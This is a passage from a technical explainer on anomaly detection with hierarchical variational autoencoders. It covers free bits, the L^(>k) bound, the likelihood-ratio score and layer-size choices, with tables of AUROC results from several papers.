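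5. Both halves of layer L−1 enter the next block down. This continues until z1^TD.

The features computed on the way down form the deterministic top-down path. At each level they combine the latent layer directly above with the features from higher up, so they summarise all the layers above. Both halves of the next latent layer and the pixels depend on this summary. In a plain chain, zL can affect the image only through the samples of every layer below it. The deterministic path gives zL a more direct route, so zL can improve the reconstruction enough to offset its KL penalty.

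To generate an image, BIVA uses only the top-down path and draws both halves of each layer from the conditional prior. The encoder shares this path's parameters.

The bottom-up samples make the approximate posterior more flexible. The coordinates of zL are independent given the samples below it, but if one of those samples shifts two coordinates in the same direction, those coordinates become correlated once we average over the possible samples. A ladder VAE's upward path is deterministic, so the coordinates of its top layer cannot become correlated this way.

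The CIFAR-10 model has grids of 16 × 16 positions in its ten lowest layers, 8 × 8 in the next four and 4 × 4 at the top. The number of values per position falls from 38 to 10, so the top layer has 160 values. That is far more than the eight in the top layer of Havtorn and colleagues' FashionMNIST model, but only about 5% of the number of pixel values in an image.

### Free bits

Skip connections do not help if a layer collapses in the first few epochs. The decoder has not yet learned to use the upper layers at that stage, so any information in them has a cost and no benefit. Free bits, a rule that Kingma, Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes the cost of the first λ nats. Training replaces the KL of each layer, averaged over the batch, with

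max( λ, KL_l )

If λ = 2, a layer with a KL of 0.5 nats adds 2 nats to the loss, and so does a layer with a KL of 1.9. Below 2 nats, the encoder therefore can't reduce this penalty by discarding information, and it can add information without increasing it. Above 2 nats, the full KL counts and the gradient is the usual one. Free bits apply only during training, and the detector computes its scores from the ordinary bounds.

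Maaløe and colleagues used λ = 2 in all their image experiments, and Havtorn and colleagues used the same value. If this allowance applies to each of the 29 latent variables in the CIFAR-10 model, it totals 58 nats, or 0.027 bits per dimension. That is small for the model as a whole but could greatly affect a top layer.

A drawback of this rule is that the encoder has no reason to remove useless variation below the threshold. On MNIST, Maaløe and colleagues continued training BIVA with λ = 0 after the main run. The negative ELBO fell from 81.20 to 80.47 nats, but the tighter estimate with 1,000 importance samples fell only from 78.67 to 78.59, so most of the improvement came from a tighter bound. A layer that was active only because of the allowance can collapse once it is removed, and plotting the KL curves again after this step would show whether that has happened.

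The allowance also makes the KL check less reliable. The useless encoder with mean 2 for every image would have a KL of exactly 2 nats, so a layer whose KL stays at the threshold may carry no information about the image.

### Training every layer to reconstruct the image

Free bits make information in the upper layers cheaper. Li and colleagues instead increase the reward for it. For each k from 0 to L−1, they infer the layers above k from the image, draw the rest from the conditional prior and compute how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The training objective averages these L reconstruction terms and subtracts the usual KL term:

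(1/L) Σ_k E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

A model trained this way is called an informative hierarchical VAE. The objective is still a lower bound on log p(x), but looser than the ELBO. The objective requires no change to the network and works with either direction of inference, but each training step needs L reconstructions instead of one.

The averaging also gives more weight to reconstruction improvements from higher layers. The inferred values of layer l appear in l of the L terms, so improvements from the top layer count in full, while those from z1 are weighted by 1/L. In a five-layer model, one nat of information in z1 must improve the full reconstruction by five nats to offset its penalty. The objective thus discourages storing pixel detail in z1 as well as encouraging the use of the upper layers.

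This second effect may explain why the plain ELBO's AUROC rose. In the three-layer informative models, it was 0.553 on FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.499 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.268 and 0.083 for the ordinary hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues. The new objective appears to have removed the reversal, though the result is close to chance.

With LLR^(>2) as the score, the informative model reached 0.930 on SVHN, while the ordinary hierarchical VAE, the ladder VAE and BIVA reached between 0.752 and 0.863. On MNIST, the informative model reached 0.974, and one of the other three did slightly better at 0.976.

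Li and colleagues present these curves as a measure of how far each model has collapsed. This measure infers collapse from detection performance, so using it as evidence that collapse limits detection is circular. The reconstructions are independent evidence. In the ordinary five-layer model, images reconstructed from the top layers tended towards T-shirts, whereas the informative model still produced different garments for different inputs. But the objective also changes the weight of low-level detail, which may account for some of the improvement on SVHN.

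### The adaptive likelihood ratio

The LLR^(>k) score requires a choice of k, and a wrong choice can be costly. In the three-layer informative model, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.684 with k = 1 and 0.930 with k = 2. Li and colleagues object to choosing k on the test anomalies and propose a weighted sum over all values:

LLR_ada = Σ_k w_k × ( LLR^(>k) − LLR^(>k−1) ), where w_k = log p(x|z>k) / log p(x|z>k−1)

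For k = 0 the weight is 1 and the contribution is zero, since LLR^(>0) is the ELBO minus itself. If every weight were 1, the sum would equal LLR^(>L−1), the score with only the top layer inferred. The weights emphasise the level where the reconstruction worsens most.

For example, suppose a three-layer model reconstructs an image with log-likelihoods of −100, −120 and −300 as k goes from 0 to 2. The weights are then 1.2 and 2.5. If LLR^(>1) is 15 and LLR^(>2) is 185, the adaptive score is 1.2 × 15 + 2.5 × (185 − 15) = 443.

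The weights reintroduce some dependence on pixel likelihood. A drop of 100 nats gives a weight of 2 if the image started at −100 but only 1.1 if it started at −1,000. Images that are easy to reconstruct in full therefore get larger weights for the same drop. This probably helps detect smooth anomalies such as SVHN, for reasons that have little to do with their content, and could hurt detection when the anomalies are more complex than the normal data.

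In the three-layer models, the adaptive score was slightly below the best fixed k on both pairs, with 0.970 against 0.975 on MNIST and 0.926 against 0.930 on SVHN. In a five-layer model it reached 0.942 on SVHN, within the four fixed choices' range of 0.927 to 0.958. The adaptive score protects against a bad choice of k, but none of the four was bad in the deeper model. Li and colleagues list SVHN results of 0.891 for the earlier method of Havtorn and colleagues and 0.875 for likelihood regret. On MNIST, the five-layer model reached 0.980, slightly below the 0.984 and 0.988 of those two methods.

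They also used the adaptive score to test four three-layer models on other anomalies. This table gives the AUROCs. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, Flower102 of flowers, and LFWPeople of faces.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Bottom-up VAE | Ladder VAE | BIVA | Informative VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.853 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
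| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.998 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.398 | 0.531 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.401 | 0.562 | 0.601 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flower102 | 0.452 | 0.565 | 0.619 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10 | LFWPeople | 0.425 | 0.630 | 0.752 | 0.830 |

The informative model was best or joint best everywhere, but it did much worse on colour photographs than on SVHN. A detector with an AUROC of 0.633 on scenes would be of little practical use.

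### Bottom-up or top-down inference

Havtorn and colleagues define both bottom-up and top-down inference, note that the ELBO is the training objective for either, and use a simple bottom-up VAE alongside the bidirectional BIVA. To keep the upper layers of the simple model active, they add connections that skip one latent layer in both the encoder and the generative model. For example, the second layer receives the image directly as well as the sample of z1.

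Bottom-up inference is easier to implement, but it is awkward for a score that uses only the upper layers. The program has to sample the lower layers to reach the upper ones, then replace those lower samples with draws from the conditional prior. The bound holds whatever lower values the encoder draws, but the discarded samples add noise. A top-down encoder can infer the upper layers first and stop before the lower ones.

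In the comparison by Li and colleagues, top-down inference did better on colour images, where the ladder VAE beat the bottom-up VAE on all four anomaly sets and BIVA beat both. On grey-scale images, neither the ladder VAE nor the bottom-up VAE was consistently better. However, the informative VAE uses the same bottom-up network as the weakest model in the table, but with a different training objective. Changing the objective helped more than changing the direction of inference, so someone with a working bottom-up model may not need to replace it.

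### Dividing the latent dimensions between layers

A top layer can also fail because it is too small. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fixed the total number of latent dimensions b and varied how a model divides them among its N layers. They assume that each layer is r times as large as the one below, which gives layer i

l_i = b × (1 − r) × r^(i−1) / (1 − r^N)

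dimensions. With b = 32 and three layers, r = 0.5 gives 18, 9 and 5 after rounding.

They describe a trade-off in choosing r. If r is small, the top layers have too few dimensions to represent an image's content, which they call information loss. If r is large, extra dimensions at the top bring diminishing benefit and may store irrelevant detail, which they call attenuation. They formalise this by giving a layer of size l a usefulness f(l) and choosing r to maximise the sum of f(l) over all layers.

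Their theorem establishes that a best ratio r exists. This is a weak result because rounding leaves only finitely many ways to divide a fixed number of dimensions among the layers, and one of them must be best. The theorem also does not give the value of r. If each additional dimension in a layer contributed less than the one before, the sum would be largest when all layers had the same size, at r = 1. The experiments do not support equal layers, so the usefulness of a dimension must also depend on its layer, which the formula does not account for.

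For the experiments, they trained three-layer bottom-up VAEs with four values of r and several other layouts, and scored the images with the likelihood ratio. They write that the upper layers are drawn from the prior, but for their published reconstructions they inferred only the top layer from the image, as in the original method. The table gives mean AUROCs. The last column is for the layout of Havtorn and colleagues, retrained by Williamson and colleagues.

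| Normal data | Anomalies | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | Original layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.715 | 0.858 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.917 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.821 | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.310 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.704 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.858 | 0.931 |

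The most reliable finding is that r = 0.1 is too small. It leaves one dimension at the top of the grey-scale models and two at the top of the colour model, and the colour model's reconstructions from that layer were uninformative. The best of the other ratios depends on the normal data. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.25, but on SVHN the difference from 0.5 is far smaller than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.059 and 0.127). On CelebA the advantage is clearer. The gain on FashionMNIST against MNIST is relative to a baseline that Williamson and colleagues retrained themselves, and their best figure of 0.948 is below the 0.984 that Havtorn and colleagues published. Williamson and colleagues used a different output distribution for grey-scale images, which may explain the lower figure.

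The total number of latent values probably changes with r, although the formula suggests a fixed budget. Williamson and colleagues say they kept the original parameterisation of the latent variables, in which the lower layers are grids and the listed sizes are values per position. If so, the colour model has 52,994 latent values at r = 0.1 and 29,558 at r = 0.75, nearly all of them in z1. A larger r then shrinks the lowest layer as well as enlarging the top one, and either change could affect detection.

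They also estimated the mutual information between the image and the top layer. The estimate tended to rise with r, but detection did not always improve with it. On CIFAR-10, the estimate kept rising well past 0.25, the ratio that gave the best detection. Someone with only normal data can therefore use such an estimate to check that the top layer carries information, but not to find the best r. Williamson and colleagues chose r by comparing results on known anomalies.

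Variation between runs is also a practical problem. With nearly equal layers of 70, 77 and 77 dimensions, the AUROC on SVHN averaged 0.682 with a standard deviation of 0.322, so the same design can produce a good detector in one run and a reversed one in another. A layout of 91, 42 and 91, which breaks the rule that layers should shrink towards the top, averaged 0.871 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

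## Inferring only the upper layers: the L^(>k) bound

If the upper layers carry information about the image, a detector can use a score that relies on them more than the ELBO does. Maaløe and colleagues proposed such a score in the paper that introduced BIVA. They infer only the layers above some level k from the image and sample the k lowest layers from the model's conditional prior. This gives a second lower bound on log p(x), written L^(>k). They expected this bound to work better than the ELBO for anomaly detection because the decoder no longer receives the local detail that makes unfamiliar images easy to reconstruct.

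### Deriving the bound

Let z≤k stand for the k lowest layers and z>k for the layers above them. The model generates from the top down, so its prior factorises as p(z) = p(z≤k|z>k) p(z>k), and

log p(x) = log ∫ p(x|z) p(z≤k|z>k) p(z>k) dz

To derive the ELBO, we multiplied and divided by the encoder's distribution over all the layers. Here we do this only for the upper layers. The integral then becomes an average, written E, over z>k drawn from the encoder and z≤k drawn from the conditional prior:

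log p(x) = log E[ p(x|z) p(z>k) / q(z>k|x) ]

Jensen's inequality moves the logarithm inside the average and gives the bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z>k) − log q(z>k|x) ] = L^(>k)(x)

Like the ELBO, it splits into a reconstruction term and a KL term:

L^(>k)(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z>k) )

The lower layers have no KL term because they come from the prior. With k = 0 the formula is the ordinary ELBO, and with k = L it does not use the encoder.

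The change removes most of the coordinates from the KL term. In the grey-scale model of Havtorn and colleagues, setting k = 1 reduces them from 1,592 to 24. But the reconstruction term still compares every pixel, and the decoder now works from local detail that is generated rather than inferred from the image. Errors in that detail lower the reconstruction term for every image, normal or anomalous.

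L^(>k) is therefore usually the looser bound. Havtorn and colleagues always found it below the ELBO in their experiments, but note that this is not guaranteed. It can be higher when the encoder approximates the posterior worse than the prior does. In the earlier example with two latent values, where the true posterior probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, an encoder that swapped them would have an ELBO of −1.525, while sampling from the prior gives a bound of −0.916. An encoder could make errors like this on anomalies.

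### Computing it for one image

To estimate L^(>k) for an image x, a program takes these steps:

1. Run the encoder on x and sample the upper layers, z(k+1) to zL.
2. Evaluate log q(z>k|x) and log p(z>k) at the sampled values.
3. Sample zk from the conditional prior given the layers above it, then z(k−1), and so on down to z1.
4. Run the decoder on the latent values and evaluate log p(x|z), the log-probability of the original pixels.
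5. Compute log p(x|z) + log p(z>k) − log q(z>k|x).
6. Repeat the first five steps with new random draws and average the results.

The negative of the average is the anomaly score.

In step 1, a bottom-up encoder reaches the upper layers only through the lower ones. Havtorn and colleagues make the encoder deterministic below layer k+1 by having each lower layer pass on the mean of its inferred distribution, and they start sampling at layer k+1. The bound stays valid because the derivation allows any distribution for q(z>k|x).

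The averaging in step 6 has to come after the logarithm. Otherwise the result is an importance-weighted bound, which approaches log p(x) as the number of draws grows, whatever the value of k, and the detector was meant to avoid that likelihood. In practice, getting close to this limit would take a very large number of draws if the lower layers have hundreds of coordinates, because almost no random draw of those layers comes close to matching the image.

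### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two bounds can rank the same images differently. Suppose a model has two latent layers. The upper layer sets a template, an average picture for images of one kind, and the lower layer adds deviations from it. Ten coordinates of the lower layer describe coarse layout and have prior variance 1, and the other hundred describe fine detail and have prior variance 0.09. The decoder adds pixel noise with variance 0.01 to each of the 110 coordinates. Suppose also that the encoder infers the lower layer exactly and the upper layer's KL term is the same for every image.

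Let C be the sum of an image's squared deviations from the template over the coarse coordinates, and F the sum over the fine ones. Under the model, a coarse deviation has a total variance of 1.01 and a fine one has 0.10, so

ELBO = constant − ½ ( C / 1.01 + F / 0.10 )

For L^(>1), the decoder receives a random lower layer that is unrelated to the image's own deviations. The expected squared error is C + F plus the sum of the prior variances, which is 19 for every image. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives

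L^(>1) = constant − 50 ( C + F )

The constants differ between the two formulas but are the same for every image. The table compares a typical normal image with three others. The last two columns give the change in each bound, in nats, relative to the normal image.

| Image | C | F | ELBO | L^(>1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign and flat | 40.4 | 0 | +35 | −1,015 |
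| Normal but blurred | 10.1 | 0 | +50 | +500 |
| Normal but rough | 10.1 | 20 | −50 | −500 |

The foreign image has the wrong layout and no fine detail. The wrong layout lowers its ELBO by 15 nats and the missing detail raises it by 50, so the foreign image ranks as more normal than the normal one. The wrong layout lowers its L^(>1) by 1,515 nats and the missing detail raises it by 500, so the order is correct. The ELBO weights a squared deviation in fine detail ten times as heavily as one in the layout because fine deviations are usually small under the model. L^(>1) weights them equally.

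Both scores miss the blurred image. It has the right layout and lacks only fine detail, and this loss of detail raises both bounds above those of the normal image. Like the ELBO, L^(>1) therefore favors smooth images. It detects the flat foreign image only because that image's coarse error is large enough to outweigh the effect of its smoothness.

The 1,015-nat difference is also less impressive than it looks, because L^(>1) varies much more than the ELBO among normal images drawn from this model. Its standard deviation is about 237 nats, compared with 7.4 for the ELBO. The foreign image is 4.7 standard deviations from the normal one in the wrong direction under the ELBO, and 4.3 in the right direction under L^(>1). The ELBO is better at detecting the rough image, which differs only in texture: it drops by 6.7 standard deviations, while L^(>1) drops by 2.1.

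These figures assume an exact average over the lower layer. With a single draw, the sampling noise for a normal image would have a standard deviation of about 405 nats, more than the spread between images. Averaging 100 draws would reduce the noise to about 40 nats.

In this example, L^(>1) measures the squared distance between an image and its template. The image's content affects this distance only by determining which template is used. An unfamiliar object would pass as normal if its outline matched a template, and a familiar object in an unusual pose might be flagged as an anomaly.

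### Reconstructions from the upper layers

The template in a trained model can't be seen directly, but the decoder's output in step 4 gives an idea of it. In the BIVA reconstructions of CelebA faces mentioned earlier, sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. Havtorn and colleagues point out that ordinary glasses are more common than sunglasses, and faces with neither are the most common. They conclude that drawing more layers from the prior moves the picture towards a local mode of the learned distribution, meaning a common kind of face near the original.

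The score relies on this behaviour to detect anomalies. If a model trained on clothes reconstructs a digit as a garment, it assigns the digit's original pixels a low probability.

But the face with sunglasses is normal. CelebA contains such faces, and a detector should accept them. If the decoder predicts bare skin where the photograph has dark lenses, the reconstruction term falls sharply over a large patch of the image, and L^(>k) would rank this face as more anomalous than one without glasses. The score could therefore cause false alarms on rare but legitimate inputs, and more of them as k increases.

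Maaløe and colleagues made similar pictures with a 20-layer BIVA trained on faces at 64 by 64 pixels. They fixed the layers above level 12, 14, 16, 17, 18 or 19 and redrew the rest. The faces varied more as fewer layers stayed fixed. In *Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator*, Cui, Wu and Han (2023) studied faces generated by a BIVA instead of reconstructions. They started from one fixed set of latent values and redrew one level at a time. Redrawing the bottom or middle layers changed the faces only slightly.

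Both experiments suggest that most of the visible content depends on layers near the top, but they do not show that each level holds a distinct kind of feature. Cui and colleagues regard the small changes in the middle layers as a weakness, because a good hierarchy should produce different kinds of variation at different levels.

The top layers can also hold too little information. Williamson and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 reconstructions were uninformative with a two-dimensional top layer, and that adding dimensions to that layer recovered more of the content.

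### Average values of the bound

Maaløe and colleagues computed L^(>k) for a 15-layer BIVA trained on CIFAR-10. Havtorn and colleagues did the same with a 10-layer BIVA and with their simpler hierarchical VAE. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension, where a higher value means a lower bound. Under the plain likelihood bound, all three models ranked the SVHN house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

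| Model | k | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN minus CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIVA, 15 layers | 9 | 20.93 | 26.76 | 5.83 |
| BIVA, 15 layers | 11 | 35.34 | 58.82 | 23.48 |
| BIVA, 15 layers | 13 | 79.36 | 121.04 | 41.68 |
| BIVA, 10 layers | 1 | 8.74 | 6.62 | −2.12 |
| BIVA, 10 layers | 2 | 19.7 | 25.1 | 5.4 |
| BIVA, 10 layers | 3 | 37.3 | 59.0 | 21.7 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 1 | 17.8 | 10.2 | −7.6 |
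| Hierarchical VAE | 2 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 9.7 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 3 | 75.7 | 93.9 | 18.2 |

The order is correct for all three values of k in the 15-layer model. At k = 13, where the model infers only the top two layers from the image, an average SVHN image requires about 128,000 more bits than an average photograph.

These bounds are useless as estimates of the likelihood, because almost all of them are far worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform guess. At k = 13, the 15-layer BIVA's bound for the photographs it was trained to model is nearly ten times that figure.

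They can be this bad because the decoder makes precise predictions. In training it always received an inferred z1, so it learned to put most of the probability within a few intensity levels of the right value. With a z1 drawn from the prior, the predictions are just as narrow but centred on the wrong values. These models use mixtures of logistic distributions, whose tails fall off exponentially, so the log-likelihood falls roughly in proportion to the size of the error. For a single logistic distribution with scale parameter s, an error of d intensity levels lowers it by about d/s nats. The 79.36 bits equal 55 nats, so a typical error at k = 13 would be about 55 times the scale parameter, and about 84 times for SVHN. This is only a rough guide, since the decoder mixes several distributions and predicts their scales separately for each pixel.

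It also explains how slight changes in appearance can greatly increase the negative log-likelihood. If the scale parameter is one intensity level, an error of ten levels out of 256 is hard to see but adds about 14 bits.

The reconstruction term must account for nearly all of the increase in L^(>k). At k = 0, the whole bound for a CIFAR-10 photograph, including both terms, is 3.12 bits per dimension in the 15-layer model, so the KL term of the top two layers is very unlikely to account for much of the rise to 79.36. In practice, the score mostly measures how badly the upper layers predict the pixels.

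Drawing only the lowest layer from the prior made the problem worse. In the hierarchical VAE, SVHN's advantage grew from about 1.1 bits per dimension to 7.6 at k = 1. The second layer of that model is a grid with more values than the image. If that layer encodes the coarse layout of any image, C in the illustrative example is close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar images. That leaves only the error in fine detail, which is smaller for smooth images.

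The order became correct at k = 2 in both models, but the dimensions of the layers suggest different reasons. At that setting, the hierarchical VAE infers only small upper layers. The lowest inferred layer of the 10-layer BIVA is still a grid of 16 × 16 positions, with at least 1,536 values (the paper gives two figures, and this is based on the lower one). So a model can get the order right without reducing the image to a short, abstract code.

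The pattern is less regular on FashionMNIST. The ELBO of Maaløe and colleagues' six-layer BIVA already ranked clothes and digits correctly, with an average difference of about 35 nats. The difference fell to 23 nats at k = 2 (107.07 for clothes and 130.39 for digits), then rose to 68 at k = 4 (228.38 and 295.95). The hierarchical VAE had ranked the two sets wrongly, and k = 1 was enough to correct the order, with 0.476 bits per dimension for clothes and 0.601 for digits.

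### How well the bound separates individual images

The spread within each dataset also grows with k, so larger differences between averages do not guarantee better detection. Havtorn and colleagues measured the AUROC of the bound for their hierarchical VAEs, using 1,000 importance samples. The k = 0 column shows results for the ordinary likelihood bound. "Inverted" again means that black and white are swapped.

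| Normal data | Anomalies | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.693 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.593 | 0.712 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.916 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.898 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.450 | 0.557 |
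| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| MNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.862 | 0.923 | 0.749 |

The paper reports 0.533 for FashionMNIST against MNIST at k = 2 in the main table but 0.712 in the appendix. The other metrics in the two rows are identical, including the AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) of 0.750. Precision is the share of flagged images that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags.

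If the published AUPRC of 0.750 is right, the AUROC can be 0.712 but not 0.533. For a given AUROC, the AUPRC is highest when the detector ranks some anomalies above every normal image and the rest below every normal image. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, as in this experiment, an AUROC of 0.533 therefore allows an AUPRC of at most 0.734. The paper also names k = 2 as the best of the bounds on this pair, which would be false at 0.533 because k = 1 reaches 0.593. The paper calls the result "only slightly better than random", which fits 0.533 better, but 0.712 is more consistent with the reported numbers.

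Even with the higher figure, the bound is a weak detector on both standard pairs. To catch 80% of the SVHN images at k = 2, it would have to flag 59.9% of the normal photographs. For digits among clothes, the share is 54.8%. Havtorn and colleagues observe that the two distributions overlap at every k. They found the same with their 10-layer BIVA, and considerable overlap in the histograms of Maaløe and colleagues, so they doubt a more expressive model would solve the problem.

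Raising k also worsens detection when the ELBO already works. With SVHN as normal data, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.992 to 0.746. In the illustrative example, the ELBO was better at detecting unusual texture, and photographs have much more texture than house numbers. The best k therefore depends on whether the anomalies are smoother or rougher than the normal data.

In the control comparison between the training and test splits of the normal data, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. As k rose from 0 to 2, it fell from 0.485 to 0.411 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.599 to 0.403 for SVHN. Values below 0.5 mean that held-out images looked slightly more normal than training images, which is hard to explain. The effect is too small to account for the rise from 0.083 to 0.693, but it is a reason to be cautious with differences of about 0.1.

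### Content or coarse errors

Maaløe and colleagues interpret the correct order at high k as a sign that BIVA uses high-level semantics to tell the datasets apart. The illustrative example suggests that the bound may instead only be responding to large, coarse errors between the image and its template. The two explanations overlap, since an image of an unfamiliar object often differs in layout from every familiar one, but they predict different results when the same content appears with different pixels.

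The Omniglot characters come close to such a test. At k = 2, a model trained on FashionMNIST detects the original characters perfectly (1.000) but does little better than chance on the inverted ones (0.557), although their content is identical. The originals have white backgrounds and FashionMNIST images have black ones, so a garment template is wrong over most of the image. The inverted characters have black backgrounds too, so they differ from the template only where the garment or the strokes are. A score based on content would be high for both versions. This is strong evidence that the size of the pixel error matters more than its meaning, at least in this model.

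The bound does reflect what the model has learned, as shown by the sum of the AUROCs in the two directions of a test. This sum is 1 if both models rank all images identically. For the CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, it is 1.075 at k = 0 and 1.085 at k = 1, so both models rank images mostly by general simplicity. At k = 2 it is 1.439. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the sum rises from 1.268 to 1.693. The score therefore depends much more on the training data once the lower layers come from the prior, even though the ranking in one direction gets worse.

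A detector that compares images with learned templates would produce both results. Its scores would depend on the training data because the templates are learned from it, and on brightness and layout because it compares pixels. Whether this counts as detecting content depends on the anomalies. Comparing templates may be enough to detect house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles, but it is less promising for an unfamiliar animal photographed in the same way as the familiar ones, because the coarse error may be no larger than usual.

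Setting k = L is a useful control. The model then draws every layer from the prior and compares the image with random generated pictures, so any detection happens without inferring anything from the image. The improvement from k = L to k = L−1 shows what inferring the top layer adds. The results of Havtorn and colleagues may already include this control, but their paper gives conflicting numbers of layers for the colour model. If the model has four layers, the averages of 75.7 and 93.9 bits per dimension at k = 3 still used an inferred top layer. If it has three, they used no inferred layer, and the correct order of the two datasets is not evidence about the information in the upper layers.

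### A more flexible prior

The bound's lower layers are only as good as the prior that generates them. In the models so far, the coordinates of a layer are independent Gaussians once the layers above are known. Cui and colleagues argue that this leaves out relations within a layer, and they correct the prior with an energy-based model:

p(z) ∝ exp( f_1(z1) + … + f_L(zL) ) × p(z1|z2) · … · p(zL)

Each f_i is a small neural network that raises or lowers the probability of a combination of values in its layer. Sampling requires Langevin dynamics, which takes repeated small steps towards higher probability and adds noise at each step. For deep models, the hierarchical VAE is trained first and the energy functions afterwards.

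Their anomaly score adapts the L^(>k) procedure. They infer the layers above k from the image, draw the others from the corrected prior and compute

E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z1|z2) + … + log p(zL) + f_1(z1) + … + f_L(zL) ]

With a BIVA trained on CIFAR-10, detection of SVHN improved as k rose. The best AUROC was 0.927 with the correction and 0.885 without it.

This comparison changes both the prior and the score, so it does not isolate the effect of the new prior. The new score leaves out −log q(z>k|x) and includes the prior density of the lower layers, which cancels in L^(>k). For a Gaussian conditional prior, that extra term averages to minus the entropy of the lower layers. The score is therefore higher when the upper layers predict the lower ones narrowly, whether or not those predictions match the image. Applying the same formula to BIVA with all the f_i set to zero would separate the two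 changes.

Cui and colleagues also ran a harder test, training a model on nine of the ten MNIST digits and having it detect the tenth. The anomalies share the pen strokes and black background of the normal data. With 4 as the missing digit, their model's AUPRC was 0.941, compared with 0.630 for an energy-based prior on a single latent layer and 0.337 for an ordinary VAE. The digit 1 was much harder to detect, with AUPRCs of 0.470, 0.336 and 0.063 respectively. They used the k = 0 score, with every layer inferred from the image, so these gains did not come from drawing the lower layers from the prior.

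## Comparing the two bounds: the likelihood-ratio score

With a large enough k, L^(>k) gives SVHN a lower average value than CIFAR-10, but it separates individual images poorly. Havtorn and colleagues attribute this to the likelihood that the bound still contains. Because L^(>k) is a lower bound on log p(x), whatever makes a smooth image likely can raise this bound too. They therefore subtract it from the ELBO:

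LLR^(>k)(x) = ELBO(x) − L^(>k)(x)

A high score marks an anomaly. It means the model describes the image much better when it infers the lower layers from the image than when it generates them from the upper layers.

The name comes from the likelihood-ratio test in statistics, which compares how well two models fit the same data. The name is imprecise here, because both bounds approximate the log-likelihood of the same image under the same model. If both were exact, the score would be zero for every image. The score measures only how much looser one bound is than the other, whereas Ren and colleagues' ratio compares two separately trained models.

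### How log p(x) cancels

Let r(z|x) = p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) be the mixed distribution that supplies the latent values for L^(>k). The upper layers come from the encoder and the lower ones from the conditional prior. L^(>k) is then the ordinary ELBO with r in place of the encoder q, so the exact shortfall of each bound has the same form:

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

L^(>k)(x) = log p(x) − KL( r(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

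Subtracting the second line from the first removes log p(x):

LLR^(>k)(x) = KL( r(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The first divergence is the error from generating the lower layers, and the second is the encoder's error. The second is unwanted because it lowers the score of an anomaly when the encoder is poor. It includes the many coordinates of the lowest layer and can be large for an image unlike any the encoder has learned from.

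Importance sampling reduces this error. Replacing the ELBO with the importance-weighted bound, which approaches log p(x) as the number of draws S grows, makes the score approach the first divergence alone. Importance sampling should be applied only to the ELBO, because applying it to both bounds would bring both towards log p(x) and the score towards zero.

### What the score still takes from the pixels

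Both divergences contain the true posterior, p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), which has the pixel likelihood p(x|z) as a factor. The algebra therefore supports a weaker claim than the conclusion of Havtorn and colleagues that the ratio performs detection in the latent space and removes the reliance on the input-space likelihood.

The earlier model with two equally probable latent values shows what cancels and what remains. It has a single layer, so k = 1 means drawing that layer from the prior. Suppose the encoder is exact and compare three images:

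| p(x) under the first value | p(x) under the second value | log p(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | −2.996 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.693 | 1.614 |

The second image is ten times less likely than the first but has the same score, because any factor of the pixel likelihood that is the same for all latent values cancels. The third image is exactly as likely as the first but has a much higher score, because its probability depends more strongly on the latent value. So the score measures how strongly the likelihood depends on the latent variables, regardless of the likelihood's overall level. This dependence is still a property of the pixels.

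Writing out the two bounds makes this more concrete. If both infer the upper layers in the same way, then

LLR^(>k)(x) = { E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − E_r[ log p(x|z) ] } − E_q[ KL( q(z≤k|z>k, x) ‖ p(z≤k|z>k) ) ]

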